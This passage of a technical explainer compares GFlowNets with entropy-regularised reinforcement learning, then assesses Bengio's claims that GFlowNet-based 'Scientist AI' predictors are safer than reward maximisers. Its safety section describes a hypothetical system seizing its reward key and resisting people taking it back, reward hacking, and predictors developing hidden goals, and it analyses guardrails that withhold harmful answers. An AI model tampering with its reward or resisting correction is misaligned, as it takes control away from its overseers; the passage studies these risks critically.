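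Stochastic GFlowNets, an approach from 2023, add the chance outcomes to the graph as steps with fixed probabilities. The samples are correct if the loss reaches zero, but here it can't, because the flow through the gamble splits evenly between A and B. That flow would have to be 2 to deliver the right amount to A and 8 to deliver the right amount to B. Training settles on a compromise that depends on the data. If A and B appear equally often, the squared logarithmic loss is smallest at a flow of 4. If a replay buffer returns B three times as often as A, the loss is smallest at about 5.7.

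*Expected flow networks in stochastic environments and two-player zero-sum games* removes the contradiction by changing the condition. When the next state is random, the flow into the current state equals the average of the flows into its possible successors, weighted by their probabilities, so the flow through the gamble is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. When the agent chooses the next state, the flows add up as before. On a tree with positive rewards, these conditions have exactly one solution, and with no random transitions they reduce to detailed balance.

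Soft RL can also handle random transitions, but it averages the soft values of the next states, which are logarithms. At α = 1, a gamble with equal chances of rewards 1 and 4 is worth (log 1 + log 4)/2 = log 2, so the agent treats it like a guaranteed reward of 2.

| Method | Weight of the gamble | Weight of C | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft RL at α = 1 | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Expected flow network | 2.5 | 3 | 45% |
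| Stochastic GFlowNet, A and B equally common in the data | 4 | 3 | 57% |

This disagreement arises because an expected flow network averages rewards, while soft RL averages their logarithms. Multiple trajectories can't explain it, because the graph is a tree. The logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms, so the expected flow network is at least as likely to choose a gamble over a certain reward, and sometimes far more likely. Given a choice between a certain reward of 100 and an even chance of 1 or 10,000, soft RL gambles half the time and an expected flow network 98% of the time.

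Neither method samples outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Expected flow networks instead guarantee that the agent chooses each action in proportion to the expected total reward available after it. The result of each step is predictable when a program assembles a molecule in a computer, but usually not when a robot moves or an agent deals with people. The original guarantee about outcomes therefore doesn't generally hold for agents acting in the world.

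The uniqueness result also covers only trees, and unfolding another graph into a tree brings back the path-count bias unless one corrects the rewards.

The same paper applies the idea to two-player games by treating the opponent's moves as chance events, and proves that exactly one pair of policies satisfies both players' conditions. But with a simple reward for winning, the agents sometimes passed up an immediate win for a move with many continuations, because flows add up over the agent's own future choices. Suppose a win has reward e⁵, or about 148, and a draw has reward 1. A move that lets the agent choose among 200 different draws has a flow of 200, so an agent choosing between that move and an immediate win takes the win only 43% of the time. Soft RL at α = 1 would do the same, since its log-sum-exp also adds up the options.

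The paper fixes this by dividing each final reward by the number of moves available to the player at each of its turns. The 200 draws then count as much as a single draw.

### Cycles, continuous spaces and zero rewards

In some construction problems, the agent can undo its steps, as when it turns the faces of a Rubik's cube or swaps neighbouring items in a list. The graph then has cycles, and trajectories can be arbitrarily long.

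Suppose s0 leads to u, u leads to v, and at v the agent can either finish the object x or go back to u. Each extra loop through u and v adds another trajectory to x, so the path count n(x) is infinite. Under the plain reward, soft RL has no optimal policy here, because the agent can always increase entropy by making another loop more likely.

The corrected reward fixes this. Let q be the backward policy's probability that u was reached from s0, and 1 − q its probability that u was reached from v. At α = 1, the trajectory with k extra laps has weight R(x) × q(1 − q)^k, and these weights sum to R(x) over all k.

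*Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (Morozov, Maksimov and colleagues, 2025) proves that Theorem 1 holds on graphs with cycles, with the same step rewards. The backward policy must be fixed and give every edge a positive probability, which ensures that the average trajectory length is finite. The result needed a new proof because the original backward induction works only on graphs without cycles.

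The definition of flow also has to change when the graph has cycles. On an acyclic graph, dividing a flow by Z gives the probability of visiting a state, but on a graph with cycles it gives the expected number of visits. With q = 1/2, the agent is certain to visit u and does so twice on average. The visit probabilities don't balance at u, because the agent uses the incoming edges at least once with probabilities 1 and 1/2, and the outgoing edge with probability 1. The expected counts do balance, with 1 + 1 coming in and 2 going out.

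Learning the backward policy on these graphs can produce very long trajectories. In the example, every q above zero gives correct samples, but the agent visits u an average of 1/q times. A balance loss can be zero at both q = 1/2 and q = 1/1000, so it does not stop the trajectories from growing.

Morozov and colleagues show that the average trajectory length equals the total flow through the intermediate states divided by Z, and they add a penalty on state flows to the loss. A stronger penalty shortens trajectories but makes sampling less accurate. When they trained detailed balance on permutations of 20 elements, a strong penalty gave an average length of 3.2 and an error of 6.4% in the mean reward. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the length rose to about 7.6 and the error fell to 3.5%. Losses that compare the flows themselves instead of their logarithms kept the average length near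 2 without a penalty, but the estimate of log Z was wrong by 43, a factor of more than 10¹⁸ in Z.

The proofs by Tiapkin and colleagues and by Deleu and colleagues assume finitely many states, so neither covers continuous spaces, such as the possible positions of atoms. In these spaces, probabilities become densities, and the entropy of a density depends on the units of measurement. But the ratio between a trajectory's forward and backward densities does not depend on the units, so the balance conditions still make sense. Morozov and colleagues point to a 2023 theory by Lahlou and colleagues that uses measure theory to extend GFlowNets to continuous spaces.

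Rewards of zero cause problems even on a small acyclic graph. A GFlowNet user might naturally set R(x) = 0 for an invalid molecule, since a flow of zero is allowed. But the corresponding return is log 0, which is minus infinity, while the reinforcement learning problem in Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem has bounded rewards. At a state from which every route leads to an invalid object, the formula for the optimal policy becomes 0/0. Zero rewards also cause problems for GFlowNet losses that compare logarithms, because a single visit to an invalid object makes the loss infinite.

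One solution is to block any step that leads only to invalid objects, if the program can detect such steps. Another is to give invalid objects a tiny positive reward, but their total reward can then exceed that of the valid objects. If a million out of 10³⁰ objects are valid with reward 1 and the rest have reward 10⁻¹⁰, the invalid ones have a total reward of about 10²⁰. A perfect sampler would then build a valid object only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

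### Trained networks that miss part of the target

The optimal policy samples in proportion to reward. On-policy training approaches it by reducing the KL divergence from the current policy to the target distribution. This divergence is an average over trajectories that the current policy generates, so a region it never visits contributes nothing.

In the running example, take a policy that always moves to s1 and then builds A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. Use the uniform backward policy and set the estimate Ẑ to 3. Trajectory balance then holds exactly on both trajectories that the policy generates:

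- For A, 3 × 1/3 = 1, which equals the reward of 1.
- For B, 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the reward of 4 times the backward probability of 1/2.

The measured loss is zero, but the policy never builds C, which should make up 3/8 of the samples. The only sign of this error is that Ẑ is 3 instead of 8, and in a real problem nobody knows the true Z.

A softmax policy never gives a step a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can become too small for training to sample the step in practice. If the probability of moving to s2 has fallen to one in a million, a batch of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no visit to s2. The loss in value from missing a region can also be small. If the target has ten equally likely regions and the policy covers nine of them perfectly but misses the tenth, its value is about 0.105 below the maximum.

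The divergence from the target to the policy heavily penalises a policy that misses regions of the target, but estimating it requires samples from the target. GFlowNet training can instead use data from a more exploratory policy. This data can also provide the coverage that Hu and colleagues' bound on sampling error requires.

The usual exploratory policy follows the model most of the time and otherwise picks a step uniformly at random. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) show this policy failing on a synthetic target with high rewards on an inner and an outer ring. The trained GFlowNet put most of its probability in one high-reward region and too little in a more distant one.

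They explain that once a model has nearly collapsed onto part of the target, both the model and the uniform policy can give the missing regions negligible probability. Suppose reaching a region takes five steps that the model almost never chooses, each from a state with ten options. If the exploratory policy acts at random 10% of the time, each step has about a 1 in 100 chance, so about one trajectory in ten billion gets there. The ring example shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in applications.

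Dall'Antonia and colleagues therefore train a second GFlowNet to explore. They multiply the main model's probability of building x by Ẑ to get the reward implied by that probability. They count x as over-allocated when this implied reward reaches a chosen fraction or multiple of R(x). The explorer is trained never to build over-allocated objects and to sample the others in proportion to a power of their reward. The main model then learns from both its own trajectories and the explorer's.

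The policy that never visits s2 implies rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. With the threshold at the true reward, only A counts as over-allocated. If the explorer uses the rewards without raising them to a power, it should build B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7, so the main model would soon be trained on C.

The explorer's target includes zeros, which would normally make a logarithmic loss infinite. The explorer's loss, divergent trajectory balance, avoids this by adding 1 inside the logarithm for trajectories to over-allocated objects, so a probability of zero gives log 1 = 0. Dall'Antonia and colleagues report that their method often found diverse high-reward objects much faster than earlier exploration methods did, on tasks that included peptides and bit strings.

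Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, go further and deliberately train on a condition that violates balance. They show that the standard conditions correspond to a reversible Markov chain that mixes the forward and backward policies equally. Their version gives the forward policy a weight w and the backward policy 1 − w. For a trajectory with m steps, the condition becomes

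w^m × Z × (product of P_F) = (1 − w)^m × R(x) × (product of P_B).

In reinforcement learning terms at α = 1, this adds log((1 − w)/w) to the reward for every step. When w is above 1/2, the added term is negative, so objects that take longer to build are sampled too rarely. At w = 0.6, ten extra steps reduce an object's relative probability by a factor of nearly 60. When w is below 1/2, the term is positive and objects that take longer to build are sampled too often. If all trajectories have the same length, the extra factor is the same for every object and a learned Z can absorb it, so the exact optimum still samples correctly.

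Training can still go wrong when every trajectory has the same length. Chen and colleagues tested the method on building sets of a fixed size, which meets this condition, and some values of the weight w greatly weakened the correlation between an object's reward and its sampling probability. They therefore start with an unequal weight and gradually return it to 1/2. Across their benchmarks, models trained with this schedule found up to ten times as many high-reward objects as models trained with the standard losses. That count was their main measure of success, but a model can find many high-reward objects without sampling them in the right proportions.

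## Why are GFlowNets said to be safer than reward maximisers?

The claim comes mainly from Yoshua Bengio, whose research group developed GFlowNets and who has worked on designs for safe advanced AI since 2023. It combines three separate arguments:

- A GFlowNet spreads probability over many good options instead of pushing for the highest reward.
- A GFlowNet can sample explanations of data in proportion to how well the evidence supports them, so a system built on it can keep track of uncertainty and act cautiously.
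- Such a system answers questions and doesn't act in the world.

The equivalence directly affects the argument about spreading probability, because soft RL spreads it in the same way. The arguments about uncertainty and about not acting depend on what the reward measures and what the actions do. A soft RL algorithm trained on the same problem would have the same advantages.

### What Bengio has proposed

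Bengio's *AI Scientists*, a blog post from May 2023, proposes AI systems that produce theories but don't act. He compares such a system to a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never runs an experiment, and writes that it "has no goal and it does not plan". GFlowNets appear only in the footnotes, where two of the four papers cited as early steps use them.

GFlowNets became central in December 2023, in Bengio's talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. He presented them as the way to train a neural network to sample theories, and himself described them as "close to maximum entropy RL".

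Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024) keeps the plan but describes the method more generally as amortised inference, a family of methods that do the heavy computation during training, as GFlowNets do.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, developed the plan into a design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories about the world, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. They list GFlowNet losses and some diffusion-based methods among several suitable training methods. They caution that researchers have tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

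The most recent version of the safety argument comes largely from LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio is scientific director. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a Predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They accept any training objective that is minimised only by the correct probabilities. A footnote cites the 2022 work on learning Bayesian networks with GFlowNets as an early implementation, but the safety argument doesn't depend on it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described the approach as getting safety by building in honesty, which he said requires changing the training objective.

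Over three years, GFlowNets went from being central to the plan to being one possible tool. The 2026 argument gives no reason to prefer a GFlowNet to another method that reaches the same probabilities.

### Spreading probability over good options

The best argument for spreading probability is based on errors in the reward. In his talk, Bengio compared a true reward with an estimate that looks close to it on any random sample of points. A system that searches hard for the highest estimated reward tends to find points where the estimate is much too high, and a more capable system is better at finding them.

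His extreme case is a system rewarded whenever a person presses a "+1" key. It could take over the keyboard and press the key itself, and it would then have a reason to stop people from taking the keyboard back. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result that such tampering, combined with self-preservation, is the optimal way to maximise reward if feasible.

A GFlowNet samples candidates in proportion to their estimated reward, so a single overestimate affects its choices less than a maximiser's. Suppose 1,000 sound candidates each have an estimated reward of 1, and one faulty candidate has an estimated reward of 100. A maximiser always picks the faulty one, while a GFlowNet picks it about 9% of the time. Whether that is rare enough depends on how bad the faults are and how many candidates have them.

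Because of the equivalence, a soft RL agent at α = 1 with the corrected reward also picks the faulty candidate 9% of the time. The maximiser in the example is ordinary reinforcement learning, with α = 0, so the example compares reinforcement learning with and without entropy regularisation. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction. They contrast reward maximisation with "reward matching" under maximum-entropy regularisation, and say that some entropy-regularised objectives cover all the plausible hypotheses.

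The user can also adjust how widely a GFlowNet spreads its probability. If the user in this example raises the rewards to the power β = 2, the faulty candidate has a weight of 10,000 against a total of 1,000 for the rest, and the GFlowNet picks it 91% of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues used exponents from 4 to 16 in their molecule tests. Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser.

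An audience member at the 2023 talk objected that reinforcement learning doesn't produce systems that maximise reward. The theorems about dangerous maximisers assume an optimal policy, and a trained network may be far from optimal. Bengio agreed that the systems of the time probably weren't reward maximisers, but he wouldn't rule it out for later ones. The same objection applies to GFlowNets, since they sample exactly in proportion to reward only at the optimum. The safety argument therefore compares idealised versions of the two, which real systems may not match.

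In an online discussion of AI safety, one commenter asked whether training language models to match a distribution might avoid the ruthless pursuit of reward. The commenter also worried that matching the whole distribution could expose more of the strange behaviours that happen to score well. The concern is fair, because a maximiser may settle on one way of exploiting a faulty reward, whereas a sampler that covers every high-reward region will find all the exploits and use each some of the time.

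Some applied papers state the safety claim as fact. In *EraseFlow*, Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025) retrain image generators to stop producing an unwanted concept, such as nudity or a company's logo. After introducing the detailed balance loss, they write that GFlowNets "avoid the reward hacking and potential mode collapse".

Their own experiments suggest a different explanation. They first used a reward model that scored how much better an image matched a safe prompt than the unwanted one. With detailed balance, training became unstable and eventually collapsed. Trajectory balance worked much better with a reward model, but their final method doesn't use one. It gives a constant reward to trajectories generated from the safe prompt and zero to all others, which teaches the generator to treat the unwanted prompt as if it were the safe one. It beat trajectory balance with a reward model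 on two of three tests of how well the erasure held up, and did slightly worse on the third.

Kusumba and colleagues say in their abstract that removing the reward model avoids hackable rewards. That explanation is more convincing than the general claim about GFlowNets, because without that model the generator has no learned score to exploit. It would apply equally to a reinforcement learning loss with the same constant reward. The collapse under detailed balance may not have been reward hacking, but it shows that a GFlowNet loss doesn't always prevent collapse.

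### Sampling explanations from a posterior

The argument about uncertainty uses a GFlowNet to sample theories. In Bayesian statistics, each theory has a prior probability, which is usually higher for simpler theories. It also has a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The theory's posterior probability, which is its probability given the data, is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

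A GFlowNet can use the prior probability of a theory x times its likelihood as the reward R(x). R(x)/Z is then the posterior probability of x, and a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples theories from the posterior.

In his talk, Bengio explained why this matters for safety with a robot that faces two doors. Two theories fit everything it has seen, and they are equally likely:

| | Left door | Right door |
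|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | People die | Cake |
| Theory 2 | Cake | Nothing happens |

A robot that settles on one theory has a 50% chance of choosing theory 2 and going left. Going left is disastrous if theory 1 is true, which it is half the time, so the overall chance of a disaster is 25%. A robot that considers both theories goes right, which is safe under either one. Ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep both theories, because either one alone explains the data equally well.

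With more than two theories, the robot needs a rule for combining their predictions. The simplest is to average the probability of harm over the posterior and reject an action if the average is above a threshold. But this can fail when the theory that correctly predicts harm has a low posterior probability. If a theory with a posterior probability of 2% predicts certain death and all the others predict no harm, the average probability of harm is 2%, and a threshold of 5% would allow the action.

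Bengio therefore proposed a stricter principle in 2024: reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. An action that passes this test is safe if the true theory is among the plausible ones. In practice, the system would search for a theory H whose joint probability with harm is above a threshold. In the example that joint probability is 2%, so only a threshold below 2% would catch the danger. The average is the sum of these joint probabilities over all theories, so the search is stricter than averaging only if it uses a lower threshold.

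The safety argument doesn't require a GFlowNet. By Theorem 1 of Tiapkin and colleagues, if a soft RL agent's reward is the log prior plus the log likelihood, with the path correction and α = 1, its optimal distribution is the same posterior. Deleu and colleagues have trained soft RL algorithms on a problem of this kind, learning the structure of Bayesian networks. The argument applies only when the reward is a posterior, up to the constant Z. A GFlowNet trained on predicted drug binding or human approval doesn't represent uncertainty about how the world works.

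The path correction and the temperature matter more here than in drug discovery. Plain soft RL's path-count bias would favour a Bayesian network with eight arrows over one with five by an extra factor of 8!/5! = 336. If the prior halves with every extra bit of description, this factor would cancel more than eight bits of preference for the simpler network.

Raising the reward to a power makes the sampler overconfident. Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 80% and a second, which predicts harm, has 20%. With β = 4, the smallest exponent in those molecule tests, the second theory would turn up only once in 257 samples on average.

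Bengio also argued in his talk that more computing power makes the posterior approach safer, whereas it usually increases the danger. A stronger reward maximiser is better at exploiting mistakes in its reward, while a larger network trained towards the posterior gets closer to the right probabilities. Bengio and colleagues repeated this point in 2025 and stressed that the training problem has a single solution. Soft RL with the corrected reward and a fixed backward policy has the same solution, so this advantage also comes from the choice of reward.

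Bengio himself raises the most serious objection to the posterior argument, which is that a trained network can include wrong theories, get probabilities slightly wrong, or leave out plausible theories altogether. Including wrong theories mostly makes the system too cautious, but leaving out a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm, and sampling from the network won't show that it is missing.

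The policy in the running example that never builds C has such a gap, even though its measured loss is zero. If A, B and C were theories and only C predicted harm, the guardrail would report no danger.

Bengio's partial solution is to make sure the system considers every theory people have written down. The system could then miss only dangers that no existing human theory predicts. In his talk, he described this as a lower-quality guarantee that no human would have found the chosen action outrageously dangerous.

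Another audience member, who works on Bayesian inference at MIT, doubted that amortised inference would cope with the variety of real-world problems. For example, a network trained to infer a scene from images may have to infer it from sounds instead. Bengio replied that neural networks are the best available tools for generalising to new cases, and that a Bayesian system should be able to report its uncertainty when it can't generalise.

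The guarantee also depends on its assumptions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines a bound on harm that Bengio and collaborators derived from this approach, in which the guardrail uses the probability of harm under the most cautious plausible theory. The note accepts the theorems as sound but asks whether anyone can enforce their conditions without assuming the safety the theorems are supposed to establish. One condition is that the true theory is among those the system considers. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues assumed that the class contains at least one correct model of the world, and defended this by letting theories be programs or texts of any length. They left open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers, since the data may not contain enough information about them.

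### Answering questions instead of acting

The remaining argument is that a system that only explains and predicts has no goals to pursue against people's wishes. In *AI Scientists*, Bengio separated the AI Scientist, a network that generates theories, from the AI Agent, a network that learns from those theories to answer questions. He called the second network an agent because someone can ask it how to reach a goal and then carry out the answer. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI.

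Bengio and colleagues gave the most developed version of the safety argument in 2026. Their Predictor learns from a fixed dataset in which most text appears as a record that someone made a claim. It then has to explain why people make these claims, and the explanation may involve goals and lies, instead of learning to talk like them. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people receive its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance.

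Formally, training must treat a predictor the same way before and after any swap of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An objective that scored one of two equally likely futures higher than the other would fail this test, because swapping them would change which predictor scored higher.

They illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the prediction of the next move influences the move. If the set-up is symmetric around zero, a predictor that respects the symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because any pull towards 5 comes with an equal pull towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, because swapping positive and negative leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore rules out some hidden goals and allows others.

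Training could also produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so they bound the probability of that. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. The probability that training produces a dangerous one is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

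The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a real network's errors could easily share a cause. A single mistaken belief about what harms people could produce all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice, and that experiments could show that R is large but couldn't prove that it is small.

Whether the equivalence matters for safety depends on what the states and actions are. When a GFlowNet builds a theory, a state is a partial theory, an action adds a piece to it, and the reward measures the theory's simplicity and fit to fixed data. A soft RL algorithm for the same problem has the same states, actions and rewards. It is an agent in the technical sense, but its actions affect only the theory it is building.

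The 2026 design excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for the later effects of its answers. The stated requirement is about where the training signal comes from, so it would exclude a GFlowNet rewarded for how users behave after reading its answers, but not soft RL used to fit theories to a fixed dataset. GFlowNets can also direct systems that take actions, such as the AI agents in *SkillFlow*.

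Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an election forecast that changes the result. In 2025 they proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. In the 2026 version, the Predictor models the effects of releasing an answer, but those effects don't feed back into the same round of training. A guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with staying silent.

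A network might also develop goals that its answers don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues require the system to reason partly through explicit statements, each with its own probability, that people can inspect. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since some of what a network represents may never appear in words.

The practical objection is that people want AI systems that act. Bengio said in 2023 that a pure scientist AI wouldn't be enough, because defending against dangerous AI would probably require an agent. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, the introduction to his 2026 interview, reports that he has since extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. It also reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically sound in practice, or ready before other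 systems overtake it.

The guarantees in the 2026 paper don't cover agents built on the Predictor. Such an agent would act in the world, so its safety would depend on how well the Predictor estimates harm and whether the guardrail stops the right actions.

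## Does a GFlowNet maximise anything?

A perfectly trained GFlowNet maximises the average log reward of the objects it builds plus the entropy of its distribution over them. This sum is a score for the whole distribution, and maximising it is different from maximising the reward of the objects.

Some papers distinguish GFlowNet training from reward maximisation in one place and describe it as maximising reward in another. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a GFlowNet loss. Its abstract says the method matches the reward distribution "instead of maximizing rewards", but its appendix proves that the method jointly maximises reward and entropy. *SkillFlow* contrasts its GFlowNet loss with methods that converge on one best strategy, then describes GFlowNet training in an appendix as "maximizing reward while maintaining policy entropy".

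These statements are compatible because "maximise" has several meanings:

- Always choosing the object with the highest reward. A GFlowNet doesn't do this. In the running example it builds B, the best object, only half the time.
- Having the highest score on some measure of whole policies. A perfectly trained GFlowNet does.
- Giving each outcome a utility and choosing whatever has the highest expected utility. A GFlowNet doesn't do this with its rewards, and no other set of utilities would explain its sampling proportions.

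### Reward plus entropy

Let p be any probability distribution over the finished objects, and give it the score

J(p) = Σ p(x) log R(x) − Σ p(x) log p(x).

The first sum is the expected log reward, and the rest is the entropy of p. Write p*(x) = R(x)/Z for the GFlowNet's target. Then log R(x) = log Z + log p*(x), and substituting this into the score gives

J(p) = log Z − KL(p, p*).

This is the value–KL identity again, applied to objects instead of trajectories. Only the KL divergence depends on p, so the score reaches its maximum, log Z, only when p is the target R(x)/Z. If we multiply the entropy by a temperature α, the same argument gives a unique optimum proportional to R(x)^(1/α).

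The running example shows the trade-off at α = 1:

| Distribution over A, B and C | Expected log R(x) | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 0.828 | 1.099 | 1.927 |
| 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8 (the target) | 1.105 | 0.974 | 2.079 |

Always building B gives the highest expected log reward, and choosing uniformly gives the most entropy. The target distribution maximises the sum of the two, even though it maximises neither separately.

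If the score used R(x) instead of log R(x), the best distribution would be proportional to exp R(x), and B's share would be 71% instead of 50%.

### Why this isn't expected-utility maximisation

An expected-utility maximiser gives each object x a utility u(x) and ranks distributions by Σ p(x) u(x). If we toss a fair coin to decide which of two distributions to sample from, the resulting mixture's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

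This property comes from the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind expected utility. The axiom says that someone who prefers lottery P to lottery Q must also prefer a coin toss between P and any third lottery S to a coin toss between Q and S. As Adeney explains in *Motivating Mixtures*, it follows that nobody who obeys the axiom strictly prefers a 50–50 mixture of two lotteries to both of them.

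The GFlowNet score violates this axiom. Always building B scores log 4 ≈ 1.386 and always building C scores log 3 ≈ 1.099, so B ranks above C. Let S also be B. Mixing B with S then gives B, which scores 1.386. A coin toss between C and S has an expected log reward of 1.242 and an entropy of 0.693, for a score of 1.936. The mixture containing C therefore ranks above the mixture containing only B, even though C alone ranks below B.

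The entropy bonus causes the reversal because entropy is a property of the whole distribution, so we can't split the bonus into a fixed amount for each object. The bonus can even make up for sometimes choosing a much worse object. If A has a quarter of B's reward, choosing between them with a fair coin toss scores exactly the same as always choosing B.

An expected-utility maximiser may choose randomly, but only among options with equal utility. To build A, B and C with positive probability, it would have to value all three equally. Every distribution over them would then be equally good, so the utilities couldn't explain why the probabilities are 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8.

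The chemist in the drug example wants a varied batch, and a utility function can reward variety if it applies to whole batches. But a maximiser of that utility would choose the best batch every time. If the best batch of eight were one A, four Bs and three Cs, the maximiser would always deliver that mix. A GFlowNet that draws eight objects independently produces it only about 12% of the time, and about a third of its batches contain no A.

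Economists have studied preferences like these. *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility* (Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2015) analyses agents that maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear function of their choice probabilities. The GFlowNet score has this form, with log R(x) as the utility and entropy as the nonlinear function. One of the paper's two conditions for recognising such agents generalises Luce's rule, under which the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The GFlowNet target satisfies Luce's original rule, since B is 4/3 as likely as C whether or not A is available.

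However, not every theory of deliberate randomisation fits a GFlowNet. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) models people who randomise because a mixture is the best option under their preferences over lotteries. In this model, whenever choice is random, adding an option can make an existing one more likely. This can't happen in a GFlowNet's target distribution, because adding an object increases Z and so reduces every other object's probability.

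GFlowNets violate the independence axiom, so results about expected-utility maximisers don't automatically apply to them. The violation doesn't make a system harmless or unusual. Adeney notes that people in experiments frequently prefer mixtures too.

### Almost any policy is optimal for something

The fact that a GFlowNet solves an entropy-regularised problem may sound significant, but almost every policy solves one. Take any policy π that gives every available step some probability. Set α = 1 and pay the agent log π(s′ | s) for each step, with nothing extra at the end. Finished objects then have value zero, and the soft Bellman equation gives a state just before them the value

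V(s) = log Σ π(s′ | s) = log 1 = 0.

By backward induction, every other state also has value zero. The Q-value of each step is therefore log π(s′ | s), and the optimal policy is exp(log π) = π. Even an untrained network that chooses its steps roughly at random is optimal if the reward for each step is the log-probability the network assigns to it.

The same sampling behaviour can also come from very different processes. Suppose a program adds fresh random noise to each log R(x) and always picks the object with the highest total. If the noise follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the program picks each object with probability R(x)/Z, exactly as a perfect GFlowNet would. We therefore can't tell from sampling proportions alone whether a system is a maximiser.

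The equivalence theorem is a stronger claim than this because its reward doesn't come from the policy it describes. Zykova-Myzina and colleagues stress that fixing the backward policy also fixes the reward, regardless of the forward policy. A developer can therefore write down the reward before training and use it to predict what training will produce, including after changing the problem.

For example, suppose we block the step from s1 to B in the running example and retrain. B now has only one parent, so the path correction disappears. The new optimal policy moves to s2 with probability 7/8 instead of 5/8, and still builds B half the time. If we instead used the old policy's log-probabilities as the reward, the retrained agent would build B only a third of the time. The results differ because the copied reward records how the old policy reached the target proportions, but only the theorem's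 reward specifies the proportions themselves.

This adjustment happens during training. If the step were blocked after training and the GFlowNet weren't retrained, it would build A every time it reached s1, and B's share would fall to a quarter. The theorem therefore supports describing GFlowNet training as the pursuit of a fixed objective, but it doesn't show that the trained network pursues anything when circumstances change.

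### Getting a GFlowNet by evaluating a random policy

Some GFlowNet policies can be found without improving a policy. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a fixed agent that chooses uniformly among the available steps, computing the average reward the agent will collect from each state. The method uses no entropy bonus and no logarithm.

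He and colleagues multiply the reward of each finished object by a factor g. Each step of the trajectory leading to the object contributes a ratio to g, which is the number of options at the state the step leaves divided by the number of parents of the state it enters. The product of these ratios is g. They prove that the random agent's value at any state is then the flow through that state times g calculated up to that state.

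In the running example, every choice has two options and B has two parents, so g is 4 for A and C, and 2 for B. The changed rewards are 4, 8 and 12.

| State | Random agent's value | g | Value divided by g |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | (4 + 8)/2 = 6 | 2 | 3 |
| s2 | (8 + 12)/2 = 10 | 2 | 5 |
| s0 | (6 + 10)/2 = 8 | 1 | 8 |

The last column matches the flows that the corrected reward gave for a uniform backward policy, so it leads to the same forward policy. The random agent averages over its options, which divides their sum by the number of options. Multiplying the rewards by that number beforehand turns the averages back into sums. Dividing by the number of parents splits each reward equally among them, as a uniform backward policy does.

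This always works on a tree. On other graphs, it works only if all trajectories to the same state have the same g. The running example meets this condition, and so does building a set of fixed size, where the number of options depends only on how many items the set already contains. The hypergrid doesn't, because reaching an edge removes options on some routes but not on others. He et al. slightly changed the rules of some sequence tasks so that the condition would hold.

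The experiments tested the method on DNA sequences, RNA sequences and small molecules, with three runs per algorithm. On DNA, the method found about as many high-reward modes as the standard GFlowNet losses and soft RL. On RNA, it found more and had nearly perfect accuracy. However, accuracy here is the average reward of the model's samples divided by the average under the target, capped at 100%. A policy that always built B in the running example would also get 100%, so this measure doesn't distinguish a correct sampler from a maximiser.

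The method shows that getting a GFlowNet policy doesn't always require searching for better policies. But the resulting policy still has the highest possible score on reward plus entropy, so how a policy is produced doesn't determine whether it is a maximiser.

Training that only evaluates a random policy can also produce an ordinary maximiser. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) studies mathematics problems in which a language model writes its solution from left to right and gets a reward only if the answer is correct. The value of a step under the random policy is the probability that random continuations from there end in a correct answer. An agent that always takes the step with the highest value never enters a branch without a correct answer if one exists, so it reaches a correct answer and maximises the expected reward.

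### From sampling to maximising

How close a GFlowNet comes to always choosing the best object depends on the reward exponent β, which has the same effect as 1/α. These are the results for a perfect sampler in the running example:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average R(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 3.25 |
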